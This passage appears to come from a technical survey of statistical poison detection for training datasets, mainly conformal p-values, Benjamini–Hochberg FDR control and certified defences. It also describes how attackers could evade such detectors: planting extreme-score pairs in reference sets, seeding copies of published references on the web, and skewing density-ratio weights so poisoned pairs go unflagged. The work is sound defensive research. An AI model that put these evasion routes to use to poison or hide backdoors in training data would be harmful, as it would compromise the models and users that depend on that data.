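Either way, a pair is flagged only if its trusted p-value is at most α + ε. The probability of flagging a clean pair is therefore at most α + ε, whatever the doubtful set contains. The first condition doesn't use the doubtful set, so contamination cannot suppress a flag that the trusted set would give at level α.

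Suppose the defender has 199 trusted references and 1,800 doubtful ones, and sets α at 0.0005 and α + ε at 0.005. The defender cannot flag anything at α with the trusted set alone, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/200. GESPI flags a pair that outscores all 1,999 references. If the doubtful set is clean, this produces about 500 false flags among 995,000 clean pairs. If the defender has trimmed the doubtful set too hard, there may be more false flags, but the average cannot exceed 4,975.

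So GESPI limits the harm that unlabelled trimming can do, but how tight that limit can be depends on the size of the trusted set. A worst-case false-positive rate of 0.05 percent would still require 1,999 trusted references. In the example, a single high-scoring contaminant in the doubtful set would also prevent GESPI from flagging any pair that scores below it, because the trusted set is too small to meet the first condition.

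Bashari, Lee and colleagues tested GESPI on shuttle and on tables of credit-card transactions and network connections. They used a model to trim the most suspicious 2.5 percent of a contaminated collection, then tried to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of flagging even one normal example. With α at 15 percent and ε at 10 percent, the error rate was close to 15 percent and varied less than when they used only the small trusted set at a level of 25 percent. On shuttle, GESPI detected nearly as many outliers as a method given labels showing which examples in the large collection were normal.

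Their theorem covers error measures that cannot get worse when the procedure flags fewer examples. The false-positive rate and the family-wise error rate have this property, but the false discovery rate (FDR) doesn't. If a list contains nine poisoned pairs and one clean one, dropping five of the poisoned pairs raises the clean share from 10 to 20 percent. A defender who combines BH lists in this way therefore can't rely on the theorem to control the FDR.

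### Attackers who target the calibration

An attacker who can write to the reference set can easily disable BH by adding a few pairs with extreme scores. These pairs don't need to contain a working backdoor. If the score measures how badly a caption fits its image, any photograph with a sufficiently unrelated caption will work.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented the first poisoning attacks on conformal prediction sets, which are lists of candidate labels built to contain the true label with a chosen probability. The attacker alters training data to make the lists for chosen examples too long or too short, so the model looks less or more certain than it should. The lists still contain the true label, so someone who checks only how often they do would miss the attack. Similarly, a contaminated reference set can make a poison detector's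 output useless while leaving its promised error rate intact.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, propose a defence that divides the reference set into parts and builds a prediction set from each. A number computed from each image determines which part it goes in. The final set includes a label only if enough of the parts' sets include it. Adding or deleting one reference image affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. If a label has 20 votes and needs 18, adding or deleting one image cannot remove it.

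This certifies, for each test image, that up to a given number of changes to the reference set cannot add a label to its prediction set, or cannot remove one. Scholten and Günnemann split 1,000 CIFAR-10 reference images into 22 parts and aimed for prediction sets that include the true label 90 percent of the time. More than 93 percent of the sets were certified not to lose a label with up to four changes, and more than 87 percent were certified not to gain one with up to 15.

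A prediction set can also serve as a poison test that flags a training image if its given label is missing from the set. The certificate would then show that an attacker cannot change certain flags, but not that the flags are correct, and it does not limit the false discovery rate.

Scholten and Günnemann set the voting threshold as though the votes were independent, but all the parts test the same example, and many of them are likely to reject an unusual clean example at once. If a defender tests at 10 percent with 40 parts of nine references each, the smallest size their conditions allow, independent votes would produce seven or more rejections of a clean example just under 10 percent of the time. The defender therefore flags any example that at least seven parts reject. Counting the possible orderings of the scores shows that this rule actually flags clean examples 18 percent of the time.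 The problem shrinks with larger parts, and in Scholten and Günnemann's experiment with 22 parts, the prediction sets contained the true label 90.2 percent of the time.

Partitioning the reference set may not be worthwhile for flagging, because ranking already limits the influence of each reference. Replacing r of the n references moves any p-value by at most r/(n+1), so a pair whose p-value is below the cut-off by more than that stays flagged.

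In the example with 5,000 poisoned pairs, suppose the defender has 41,979 reference pairs and the poison still outscores every clean pair. If the defender splits the references into 21 parts of 1,999, runs BH with each part and flags by majority vote, an attacker can disable the test by getting one high-scoring pair into each of 11 parts. If the defender keeps the references together, BH can still flag the poison even with 19 high-scoring pairs among them. Every poisoned test pair then has a p-value of at most 20/41,980. BH can flag pairs with that p-value if it flags at least 4,765 in total, and there are 5,000 poisoned pairs.

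Partitioning makes more sense for the training data behind a score, since one altered example can change a trained model in ways that are hard to predict. Scholten and Günnemann train a separate classifier on each part and score a label by how many classifiers vote for it. With 100 classifiers on CIFAR-10, they certified that 34 percent of prediction sets would not lose a label if an attacker altered up to four training images. Backdoor attacks typically use hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples, far more than this guarantee covers. For a detector like RPP, partitioning would also have the same drawback as cross-fitting, but worse, since each classifier would be trained on only a hundredth of the poison.

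Scholten and Günnemann point out that an attacker who knows the reference set could also manipulate training so that the model behaves differently on those examples than on new ones. For instance, if a defender publishes the reference pairs, an attacker could plant copies of them on web pages so that the scoring model trains on the reference pairs but not on the test pairs. Defenders therefore have a reason to keep their reference pairs private and to search the training data for copies.

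## Clean reference data from a different source

Checking thousands of reference pairs by hand is slow, so a defender may prefer to use a collection that somebody else has already checked. Suppose the defender ranks scraped web pairs against a news agency's archive of captioned photographs, in which every pair is clean. Some clean web pairs have file names or price lists as captions, which the agency's editors would have rejected. If the score measures how badly a caption fits its image, those clean pairs may score higher than every pair in the archive.

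### Why the false discovery rate is fragile

This does little harm in a single test. If one clean web pair in a thousand has such a caption, a test with a cut-off of 0.05 flags about 5.1 percent of clean pairs instead of 5 percent.

The FDR for a whole dataset is much more sensitive. In the earlier example, 5,000 of the dataset's one million pairs are poisoned, and the reference set has 1,999 pairs. Suppose the defender flags every pair with the smallest possible p-value, 0.0005, and this catches all the poisoned pairs.

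| Extra probability of flagging a clean pair | False-positive rate | Clean pairs flagged | Clean share of flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05% | about 500 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.15% | about 1,490 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 1.05% | about 10,450 | 68% |

An extra false-positive probability of 0.001 is negligible next to a cut-off of 0.05, but at a cut-off of 0.0005 it triples the false-positive rate to 0.0015. With 199 clean pairs for every poisoned one, that has a large effect on the list of flagged pairs.

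BH makes this slightly worse when the reference set is large enough to allow finer cut-offs. It estimates the number of false flags from the cut-off alone, so it counts the extra clean pairs as discoveries and loosens the cut-off. At a target of 10 percent, it would raise the cut-off from 0.00056 to 0.00067 in the second row and to 0.00166 in the third, making the clean shares 25 and 70 percent.

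A general shift in the scores can also cause too many clean pairs to be flagged, even without any strange captions. Suppose both sets of clean scores are normally distributed, but the web scores are higher by half a standard deviation. With a very large reference set, a cut-off of 0.05 flags 12.6 percent of clean web pairs, two and a half times the intended rate. A cut-off of 0.0005 flags 0.26 percent, more than five times the intended rate, and 34 percent of the flagged pairs are clean.

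### Total variation distance

The usual measure of such a mismatch is the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Let P be the distribution of reference scores and Q that of clean test scores. With the reference scores fixed, the test flags a pair if its score falls in some set A. A clean test pair does so with probability Q(A), which is at most P(A) plus the distance. The average of P(A) over reference sets is at most t, since P(A) is the false-positive rate for a test pair from the reference population. If the test pair is independent of the reference pairs, it follows that

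$$\Pr(p\le t)\le t+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the same bound for prediction sets and adds that estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the two densities.

Barber, Candès and colleagues prove a more general result in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. They compare the whole list of scores, R(Z), with the list R(Zⁱ) obtained after the test example and reference example i trade places. The increase in the error probability is at most

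$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big).$$

This holds even if the examples depend on each other or each reference comes from a different source. For independent examples, each term is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped examples. The factor of two comes from the general argument, and the direct argument avoids it when all the references share one distribution.

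The distance is between scores, so differences in punctuation or image size matter only if they affect the score. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bounds further by replacing total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. A conformal test only checks whether a score is high enough, so differences that do not change the chance of exceeding the threshold do not matter.

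Neither distance shows whether a mismatch will produce too many errors or too few, and Barber and colleagues point out that nobody can tell in advance without further assumptions. The defender with the news archive can make an informed guess that the test will raise too many false flags, because edited captions should fit their images better than web captions do. A reference set with looser captions than the training data would instead let poison through.

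All these bounds add the distance to the cut-off. A distance of 0.01 is tolerable when the cut-off is 0.05, but when the cut-off is 0.0005 it allows a false-positive rate 21 times the intended one.

### A bound for BH

In *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, Choi (2026) works out how such mismatches affect BH. The setting is molecule screening, where a scientist wants a list of promising compounds with few duds. Choi ranks each candidate against known duds, which correspond to clean pairs, while promising compounds correspond to poisoned ones.

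The analysis starts from the minimum number of pairs that BH must flag if it flags any. For k clean references, m pairs under test and a target FDR of α, it is

$$L=\left\lceil\frac{m}{\alpha(k+1)}\right\rceil$$

pairs, or 5,000 in the example above at a target of 10 percent.

Even without a mismatch, this minimum limits how often BH can flag anything when few pairs are poisoned. If only 2,500 pairs are poisoned, every list of 5,000 or more is at least half clean, so BH can produce a list at most 20 percent of the time if the FDR is to stay below 10 percent. With 300 poisoned pairs, the limit is about 10.6 percent, however good the score is.

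The same number appears in Choi's Theorem 1, which covers a mismatch. Let ε be the total variation distance between the scores of clean reference pairs and clean test pairs, and π₀ the clean share of the pairs under test. With independent scores,

$$\mathrm{FDR}\;\le\;\pi_0\left(\alpha+\varepsilon\,\frac{m}{L}\right)\;\le\;\pi_0\,\alpha\,\big(1+(k+1)\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The proof considers one clean test pair at a time. If the pair's score came from the reference distribution, the pair would contribute at most α/m to the FDR, as in the ordinary theory. Any list has at least L members, so a single clean pair makes up at most 1/L of it. Using the score's true distribution instead of the reference distribution therefore adds at most ε/L to the pair's contribution. Summing these contributions over the clean pairs gives the bound.

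With 1,999 references, a distance of 0.0001 raises the limit on the FDR from 10 to about 12 percent. A distance of 0.001 raises it to about 30 percent, not far above the 23 percent in the table. At 0.01 the limit exceeds 100 percent, which is too high to constrain the FDR.

The bound gets worse as the reference set grows, because BH can then flag shorter lists. Suppose that one clean web pair in a thousand outscores the whole archive, and that the score misses the poison completely. There are about 995 of these odd clean pairs. With 1,999 references, BH needs 5,000 flags, so it almost always flags nothing. With 19,999 references, it needs only 500, so it flags the odd pairs. Every pair on the list is then clean, and the FDR is near 100 percent.

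A second form of the theorem uses the density ratio instead. If every range of scores is at most Γ times as common among clean test pairs as among references, the FDR is at most π₀Γα, whatever the size of the reference set. When file-name captions are half as common in the reference set as on the web and everything else matches closely, Γ is about 2 and the limit is about 20 percent. If pairs with these captions are absent from the reference set and score higher than everything in it, Γ is infinite. A defender who has to borrow reference data should therefore worry more about the kinds of high-scoring clean pairs it leaves out than about how closely it resembles the training data on average.

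### How bad the worst case is

Choi also constructs examples where a tiny mismatch destroys control of the FDR. The reference scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most clean test scores are too, but a share ε of them equal 2. Every target scores −1, so the test can never find one. With π₀ and α fixed, the FDR approaches 100 percent in a large dataset whenever

$$\varepsilon>\frac{1}{\pi_0\,\alpha\,(k+1)}.$$

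The mismatch needed is inversely proportional to the size of the reference set. With 1,999 references, a 10 percent target and 99.5 percent clean pairs, the required mismatch is just over 0.5 percent.

Choi's numerical example uses 999 references and 2,000 test candidates, of which 80 percent are duds. BH returns a list only if at least 20 candidates have the high score. If each dud has a 1.5 percent chance of the high score, 24 duds get it on average, and the chance that at least 20 do is 82.1 percent. Every list consists entirely of duds, so the FDR is at least 82.1 percent when the nominal level is 10 percent.

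This is a worst case because the score does not help find poisoned pairs. When a score does find them, false flags make up a smaller share of the total. If 0.6 percent of clean pairs outscored all 1,999 references in the million-pair dataset, and the score also caught all 5,000 poisoned pairs, about 56 percent of the flagged pairs would be clean. That is well below 100 percent but still far above the target. The defender does not know beforehand whether the score will find the poison, since a score that works against one attack may miss another.

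An experiment on real molecules shows a less extreme failure. AqSolDB is a collection of solubility measurements, and Choi used 9,980 molecules from it. The task was to find highly soluble ones using the score of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. In each of 1,000 runs there were about 200 insoluble reference molecules and 2,000 candidates, 80 percent of them insoluble. (Insoluble here just means below the chosen solubility level.)

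When the references were a uniform sample of insoluble molecules, BH had an FDR of 4.0 percent at a target of 10 percent. Choi then favoured references with a high log-P, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. The FDR rose to 20.6 percent, probably because the model predicts especially low solubility for such molecules, so ordinary insoluble candidates outscored them. When Choi favoured references with a low log-P instead, the FDR fell to 0.03 percent, but BH found only 0.06 percent of the soluble molecules.

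### Dividing by the wrong number

A separate problem arises when the borrowed collection contains labelled poison as well as clean pairs. Some conformal methods compare a test score only with the clean examples but divide by the size of the whole collection. With n labelled examples, K of them clean, this "clipped" p-value is

$$p_{\text{clip}}=\frac{1+\#\{\text{clean reference scores at least as large as the test score}\}}{n+1}.$$

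This p-value equals the ordinary conformal p-value multiplied by (K + 1)/(n + 1), so if half of a benchmark collection is poisoned, every p-value is about half as large as it should be.

The clipped version is meant for a collection with roughly the same clean share as the data under test. The smaller p-values then compensate for BH's caution when many test examples are not clean. Choi shows that it controls the FDR if clean examples are at least as common in the labelled collection as in the test data. Otherwise control can fail, even when clean scores have exactly the same distribution in both. If the clean share is c in the collection and π₀ in the test data, the worst possible FDR in large samples is

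$$\pi_0\,\min\{1,\alpha/c\}.$$

At a target of 10 percent, this limit is 40 percent when 20 percent of the collection and 80 percent of the test data are clean. It is 19.9 percent when the collection is a benchmark that is half poison and the test data is a web dataset that is 99.5 percent clean. Choi proves that some score and pair of populations come arbitrarily close to the limit, though a given detector may do better.

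In a simulation, clean scores followed a normal distribution with mean 0, target scores followed one with mean 3, and both were grouped into eight bins. The simulation used 999 labelled examples, 2,000 candidates and 20,000 runs. With the same 20 and 80 percent shares, clipped p-values gave an FDR of 30.4 percent and found 95.4 percent of the targets. Ordinary conformal p-values gave an FDR of 4.0 percent and found 62.8 percent. On AqSolDB, clipping led to an FDR of 39.0 percent even with uniformly sampled references.

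The defender can avoid this failure by dividing by the number of clean references plus one, but this does not correct for differences between clean scores.

### Reweighting the references

If the defender knows how the two clean populations differ, the test can compensate. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, give each reference a weight w(x), which depends on its observed features x. The weight is the density ratio: how many times as common examples with those features are in the test population as in the reference population. For a test pair with features x and score s, and with larger scores suspicious, the weighted p-value is

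$$p=\frac{w(x)+W_s}{w(x)+W},$$

where W is the total weight of all the references and W_s is the total weight of those that score s or higher. With equal weights this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose cartoons make up 4 percent of clean web pairs but only 1 percent of the archive. Each cartoon then gets a weight of 4 and each photograph a weight of 0.97. The reference set has 989 photographs and 10 cartoons, and a suspect cartoon scores below two of the reference cartoons and above everything else. Its ordinary p-value is 3/1,000, or 0.003. Weighting changes the numerator to 4 + 4 + 4 and the denominator to about 1,003, so p rises to about 0.012.

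The correction lowers the test's resolution. No cartoon can now get a p-value below about 0.004, compared with the ordinary minimum of 0.001. If the archive contained no cartoons, the density ratio would be infinite and weighting could not help. The method also assumes that the chosen features explain the whole difference between the two sources. If web cartoons have looser captions than archive cartoons, weighting by how common cartoons are will not correct for that difference.

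Poisoned data makes w especially hard to determine, because the ratio must describe the *clean* part of the training set. A defender might derive the weights from a classifier trained to tell archive pairs from suspect pairs, but the classifier would also learn what distinguishes the poison. Suppose captions about bananas make up 0.05 percent of the clean pairs in both collections, and an attacker adds enough poisoned banana captions to make up 0.5 percent of the training set. Banana captions then look 11 times as common there as in the archive. With 1,999 references, a weight of 11 raises the smallest possible p-value for such a caption from 0.0005 to about 0.0055. In a dataset of one million pairs, BH could flag pairs at that p-value only if it flagged nearly 55,000 in total, so the 5,000 poisoned pairs would go undetected.

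Jin and Candès bound the FDR of their own selection method when the defender estimates the weights from separate data. If every estimated weight is within a factor of γ of the true one, the FDR is at most about γ² times the target. For a 10 percent target, that limit is about 14.4 percent when γ is 1.2 and 40 percent when γ is 2.

In Barber and colleagues' method, the defender fixes the weights in advance based on how trustworthy each source seems, instead of estimating a density ratio. Their bound becomes a weighted average of the distances, so references from a doubtful source do less harm. If the data turn out to be exchangeable, the usual guarantee still holds exactly, which is not true with incorrect density-ratio weights. But if every reference comes from the same archive, lowering all the weights mainly makes the p-values coarser, and with all weights at zero the test raises no false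 alarms only because it flags nothing.

### BH with weighted p-values

With known weights, each weighted p-value is valid on its own, but BH has a weaker guarantee when applied to a whole list of them. The proof for ordinary conformal p-values relies on positive dependence, which arises because low reference scores make all the p-values small together. A weighted p-value may instead be small because of the weights of the references that happened to enter the set, and the other p-values may then be larger. Jin and Candès construct a case where positive dependence fails. They also prove that BH controls the FDR in the limit of a large reference set with bounded weights, and it did so in all their experiments. They leave open whether BH always controls the FDR with a finite reference set.

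Weighting does not guarantee that the false discovery rate (FDR) stays within its target. *Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) gives two counterexamples, calculated in exact fractions to rule out rounding error. The one with realistic settings has 80 references and eight test units, and its largest weight is 137 times the smallest. Its FDR is 11.36 percent, against a target of 10 percent.

The excess comes from a few heavily weighted references, whose number varies by chance between reference sets. This variation shifts many p-values at once. In Lim's example, a block of non-null test units shares a p-value close to one of BH's limits. The variation that makes false discoveries more likely also determines whether BH counts this block, and together these effects raise the average FDR above the target.

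Lim proves that the relative excess is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{Bm}{n\alpha}}$$

when this quantity is small, where B is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. In numerical searches with up to 1,024 test units, the FDR never exceeded 1.52 times the target, and it came near that figure only with extreme weights. Where B was at most a tenth of n, the relative excess stayed below 0.17 times the square root. Lim offers this as a rule of thumb without a guarantee. The excess may also be smaller in outlier detection, the closest setting to a search for poison. In a simplified model, Lim finds that the leading term produces no excess there once B/n is small enough.

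Lim uses the proved bound to construct a safe procedure, in which the defender runs BH at a lower level. The procedure needs too many references to be useful for a web dataset. To keep the proved excess within 30 percent at a target of 10 percent, n/B has to be about 380 times the number of test units. For a million pairs and the cartoon weights, the defender would need more than a billion references.

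Jin and Candès restore exact control with *weighted conformalized selection*. For each test pair j, the method does the following:

1. It recalculates the p-values of all the other test pairs, treating pair j as an additional reference with its own weight.
2. It sets the p-value of pair j to zero and runs BH on the resulting list. Call the number of flags Rⱼ.
3. It provisionally flags pair j if its original weighted p-value is at most αRⱼ/m.

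The provisional flags may be based on lists of different lengths, so a pruning step makes them consistent. The simplest version finds the largest r for which at least r provisionally flagged pairs have Rⱼ ≤ r, and keeps only those pairs. Randomised versions keep more pairs.

The method works because adding pair j to the references removes the troublesome dependence. If pair j is clean, then given the unordered collection of references and pair j, the p-value of pair j is independent of the recalculated ones. The FDR is then at most α for any number of references, provided the weights are correct and the examples are independent. Running the procedure directly on a million pairs requires a million runs of BH, each on a million p-values.

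Jin and Candès tested both methods on two drug-screening datasets, and both methods stayed within the target. But they knew the weights because they had chosen the calibration molecules using probabilities they set themselves. Someone who borrows a curated archive has no such record of why its editors kept one pair and rejected another.

### A verified sample from the training pool

The defender can avoid the mismatch by drawing the references from the dataset under test. They shuffle the training pool and take out a random sample, which Choi calls a pilot sample. They then check every pair in it and use the clean ones as the reference set. On average, file-name captions, cartoons and duplicates are as common in the pilot sample as in the rest of the pool. The clean pilot pairs and the remaining clean pairs are exchangeable because they were separated at random, so no density ratio is necessary.

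The same step could solve RPP's problem with training history. A defender could train the preliminary model on the whole suspect dataset before drawing the random sample. The pilot images would then have been used in training in the same way as the images still under test, so their scores would be exchangeable too.

Most of the work is in checking the sample. At ten seconds a pair, a reviewer can check 2,000 clean references, the minimum for CC3M with 16,500 poisoned pairs, in less than six hours. An attack with 300 poisoned pairs requires 110,000 references, which would take about 300 hours. Label-Trim could cut this to a small fraction by having the reviewer check only the highest-scoring references. With or without Label-Trim, the reviewer has to recognise poison, which is difficult when the trigger is inconspicuous and the attacker has left a correct caption in place.

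The sample also has to actually be drawn at random. Choi warns that the proof does not cover a pilot chosen by its features, or one that the reviewer stops enlarging after seeing enough labels of some kind. A defender who wants more cartoons in the sample can draw them with a higher probability, as long as the procedure records the probabilities. These supply the weights that a borrowed archive lacks. If the sample is a small part of the pool, each reference gets a weight close to one divided by its sampling probability.

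Pooling a small pilot with a large archive helps when the clean scores match. In a simulation with normally distributed scores and a pilot of 100, pooling matching data raised the share of targets found from 69 to 82 percent. When the clean test scores were one standard deviation higher than the archive scores, pooling gave a false discovery rate of 26.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for the pilot alone.

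The AqSolDB results show the same trade-off. Each entry gives the FDR and then the share of soluble molecules found, at a target of 10 percent.

| References | Outside sample uniform | Outside sample favours high log-P | Outside sample favours low log-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only | 4.0% / 8.0% | 20.6% / 40.5% | 0.03% / 0.06% |
| Outside plus pilot of 100 | 7.8% / 15.6% | 17.7% / 35.2% | 1.9% / 3.8% |
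| Pilot of 100 only | 3.4% / 6.9% | 3.4% / 7.1% | 3.9% / 8.6% |
| Outside plus pilot of 500 | 8.5% / 16.1% | 11.6% / 22.6% | 4.0% / 7.8% |
| Pilot of 500 only | 7.7% / 14.7% | 7.3% / 13.9% | 7.7% / 16.1% |

The pilot alone stays below 10 percent in every column. With 500 checked molecules, it also finds nearly as many soluble ones as the pooled set does with a good outside sample, so pooling adds little.

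Could the defender pool the two sets and correct for a possible mismatch? Let the pilot contain b clean references and the archive K. In the worst case every archive score is lower than every test score, so the archive adds nothing to the count in the numerator of a p-value but adds K to the denominator. Choi proves that the limit on the FDR then grows by a factor of

$$\frac{K+b+1}{b+1}.$$

Dividing the target by this factor restores control for any archive, but it also cancels the benefit of pooling. With 1,000 pilot references and 9,000 from an archive, the smallest p-value falls from 1/1,001 to 1/10,001, and the corrected target falls by the same factor of about ten. For a million pairs at an original target of 10 percent, BH still needs 9,991 flags at the smallest p-value, the same number as with the pilot alone. Any archive pair that outscores a test pair raises the test pair's p-value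 and makes it harder to flag, so corrected pooling flags only pairs that the pilot alone would also have flagged.

Choi's result applies to this correction and does not rule out other ways of using outside data. GESPI, the method of Bashari and colleagues, can benefit from an archive because the defender accepts a higher worst-case error rate. Its guarantee does not cover the FDR, however.

The archive can also help train the score. The pilot's guarantee holds for any score that treats pilot and test pairs alike, so a mismatch in the archive could make the detector less effective but would not invalidate its p-values.

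## Checking exchangeability and testing whole batches

A defender who borrows a clean archive cannot directly check whether its pairs are exchangeable with the clean pairs under test, but can examine the p-values. If they are exchangeable, the clean pairs' p-values are spread about evenly over the possible values, and poisoned pairs add extra small ones.

A mismatch between the archive and the clean data can produce the same excess of small p-values. Suppose two datasets each have a million pairs, tested against 1,999 references. In the first, the archive matches the clean data, and 5,000 poisoned pairs outscore every reference. The second has no poison, but 5,000 clean pairs have file names for captions and outscore every reference. Both datasets give about 5,500 p-values of 0.0005, with the rest spread evenly. Someone has to look at the pairs to tell the two cases apart.

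### Reading a histogram of p-values

Suppose the defender sorts the million p-values into 20 bins of width 0.05. With a matching archive and 5,000 poisoned pairs, each bin should hold about 49,750 clean pairs, and the first bin should also hold the poison. The height of the flat part on the right then gives an estimate of the poisoned share. Storey's estimator counts the p-values above some value λ:

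$$\hat\pi = 1-\frac{\#\{p_i>\lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)}.$$

With λ = 0.5 and 497,500 p-values above it, the estimate is 1 − 497,500/500,000, or 0.5 percent.

Real histograms are bumpier than this because all the p-values share one reference set. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) shows that they follow a Pólya urn, a process in which each outcome becomes more likely after it occurs. A new clean score is equally likely to land in any gap between the scores already present, so an interval that already contains many test scores has more gaps and tends to gain more scores. With 1,999 references, the number of clean pairs in one bin has a standard deviation of about 4,900, so 5,000 poisoned pairs would not stand out in the first bin, but they would at the smallest p-value, 0.0005. About 500 clean pairs should have that p-value, and the number would reach 5,500 by chance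 for only about one reference set in 60,000.

A histogram can be uneven without poison. If clean web scores are half a standard deviation higher than archive scores, the last bin holds 1.6 percent of the pairs instead of 5 percent. Poison could explain this drop only if it made up at least 68 percent of the dataset, so a shortage in the upper part usually indicates a problem with the reference set. If the web scores vary more than the archive scores, both ends of the histogram hold too many pairs. *General Behaviour of P-Values Under the Null and Alternative* (2020) similarly traces two uneven shapes under a true null to a test variance set too low or too high. But the file-name captions leave the upper part flat, just as poison does.

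A flat histogram can also be misleading. If the defender uses unchecked random pairs from the suspect dataset as references, the histogram is flat however much poison there is. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives a less obvious example with two correlated, normally distributed quantities, x and y. The score measures how well y fits x. After 10,000 examples centred on (0, 0), the centre moves to (20, 10). The two clouds of points don't overlap, but y fits x exactly as well as before, so the p-values stay uniform. A much smaller move, to (2, 2), changes the fit and makes the histogram visibly uneven.

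A score that measures only how well a caption fits its image likewise cannot reveal poison whose captions fit, as in the label-consistent attack. In Hallberg Szabadváry's example, adding a second score based on distance from the centre of the original data reveals the shift. The combined score may still fail to detect other changes, and an attacker who knows the score might be able to find one it doesn't detect.

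### An audit with verified pairs

The defender can find out whether the archive or the poison caused an excess of flags by drawing pairs at random from the dataset under test, verifying that they are clean, and counting how many the test flags. These pairs could also serve as a reference set, so the audit is mainly useful for checking a much larger borrowed one.

At the promised false-flag rate of 0.0005, an audit of 6,000 verified pairs should produce 3 flags on average. If the true rate is three times higher, it should produce 9. A defender who rejects the archive at 7 or more flags will reject it 3.4 percent of the time at the promised rate and 79 percent of the time at the tripled rate. With only 100 pairs, the expected counts are 0.05 and 0.15. The audit then produces no flags 95 percent of the time at the promised rate and 86 percent of the time at the tripled rate, so it can hardly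 distinguish the two.

Even an audit of 6,000 pairs estimates the rate only roughly. If it produces three flags, the expected number, the rate could still be as high as about 0.0013 at 95 percent confidence. The audit would show that the rate is at most 0.0005 only if it produced no flags.

The guarantee is also only an average over reference sets, so an unlucky set can fail the audit even if the archive matches. Suppose there are 1,999 exchangeable references and the test flags only pairs that outscore all of them. It flags seven or more pairs when the seven highest scores among all 7,999 pairs belong to audited pairs, which happens 13 percent of the time without any mismatch. The defender would have to set the threshold at 11 flags to bring that probability below 5 percent. Bad luck and a mismatch both produce too many false flags, but adding references from the same source only helps with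 bad luck. To fix a mismatch, the defender needs a different source.

When the test has already found a lot of poison, inspecting the flagged pairs takes much less work. In the million-pair example with 5,000 poisoned pairs, about 9 percent of the flagged pairs are clean if the archive matches, and about 23 percent if the false-positive rate is three times too high. If the defender inspects a random sample of 100 flagged pairs and treats 15 or more clean ones as a warning, the false-alarm probability is about 4 percent and the chance of noticing the higher rate is about 98 percent. This assumes that the reviewer can recognise the poison.

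### What planted poison measures

None of these checks measures the miss rate. The defender can estimate it by making some poisoned pairs, adding them to the dataset and counting how many the test flags. If the defender plants 500 pairs and the test flags them all, the miss rate for that kind of poison is below about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence.

The result for one kind of planted poison does not carry over to other kinds. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the CLIPScore filter caught nearly all the poison from a simple patch attack but hardly any from C² Attack, so a defender who had planted only patches would have greatly overestimated the filter's protection against C² Attack. The number of planted examples also matters when the score comes from a model trained on the suspect data, as in RPP, because that model may learn a trigger that appears 500 times but not one that appears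 50 times.

Planting more varieties helps, but no list can cover every attack. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a worst-case result for a detector that has the whole training set, knows the distribution of clean data exactly, and only has to decide whether the set contains a backdoor. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector does no better than chance for some clean distribution and some attack. This holds even if clean and poisoned data may overlap only slightly. With finitely many possible examples, the training set needed grows roughly as the square root of their number, which is astronomically large even for small images. The theorem does not imply that a given detector fails against a given attack, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that many detectors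 work in specific settings. They also note that almost all published defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, which doesn't measure how often a clean model would raise an alarm.

### Comparing a dataset with an earlier clean version

Some methods detect poisoning by testing for a departure from exchangeability. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) consider a data source that was once known to be clean but that someone may have altered since. Their Conformal Separability Test compares the clean version D with the later version P.

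For an input x and each possible label y, the test computes one conformal p-value relative to D and another relative to P. A large p-value means that the label is plausible. The test then looks for a label that is plausible under both:

$$p_\cap(x)=\max_y\,\min\{p_D(x,y),\,p_P(x,y)\}.$$

The test flags the input if this number is at most a threshold ε. Suppose x is a picture of a stop sign with a trigger on it. Under the clean data, "stop" has a p-value of 0.60 and "speed limit" has 0.02. Under the poisoned data, "stop" has 0.03 and "speed limit" has 0.70. The smaller p-value is 0.03 for "stop" and 0.02 for "speed limit". The larger of these is 0.03, so the test flags the picture at ε = 0.05.

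Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack in the same terms. Let x′ be the input with the trigger, y its true label and y′ the attacker's label. The attack is (1 − r)-effective on this input if

$$p_D(x',y')<\min\{r,\;p_D(x',y)\}\quad\text{and}\quad \max_{z\ne y'}p_P(x',z)\le r<p_P(x',y').$$

In words, the attacker's label is implausible under the clean data, and less plausible than the true label, but it is the only plausible label under the poisoned data. No label is therefore plausible under both datasets at the threshold r, so the test by definition flags every input on which the attack is effective.

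Their main theorem assumes that the clean data are exchangeable and puts no limit on the attacker's computing power. It shows that an effective attack pushes the probability that a label is plausible under both versions below (1 − ε)². At ε = 0.1, an effective attack therefore gives a probability below 0.81, while two independent clean datasets should give at least 0.81. This weak bound separates an effective attack from clean data in principle, but it does not show that the test catches nearly all triggered inputs.

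The proof of the limit for clean data also has a gap. It assumes that D together with a test example is independent of P together with the same example, which is impossible if the example is random. A simpler argument avoids this assumption. Each version classifies the true label of a clean input as implausible with probability at most ε, so the probability that at least one does is at most 2ε. At ε = 0.1, the limit on false flags becomes 20 percent instead of 19.

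Esfandiari and colleagues put small patches on images from CIFAR-10 and from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, then tested held-out images, half of them with the patch. The table gives results at ε = 0.1.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Triggered inputs missed | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 47.8% | 0.4% |
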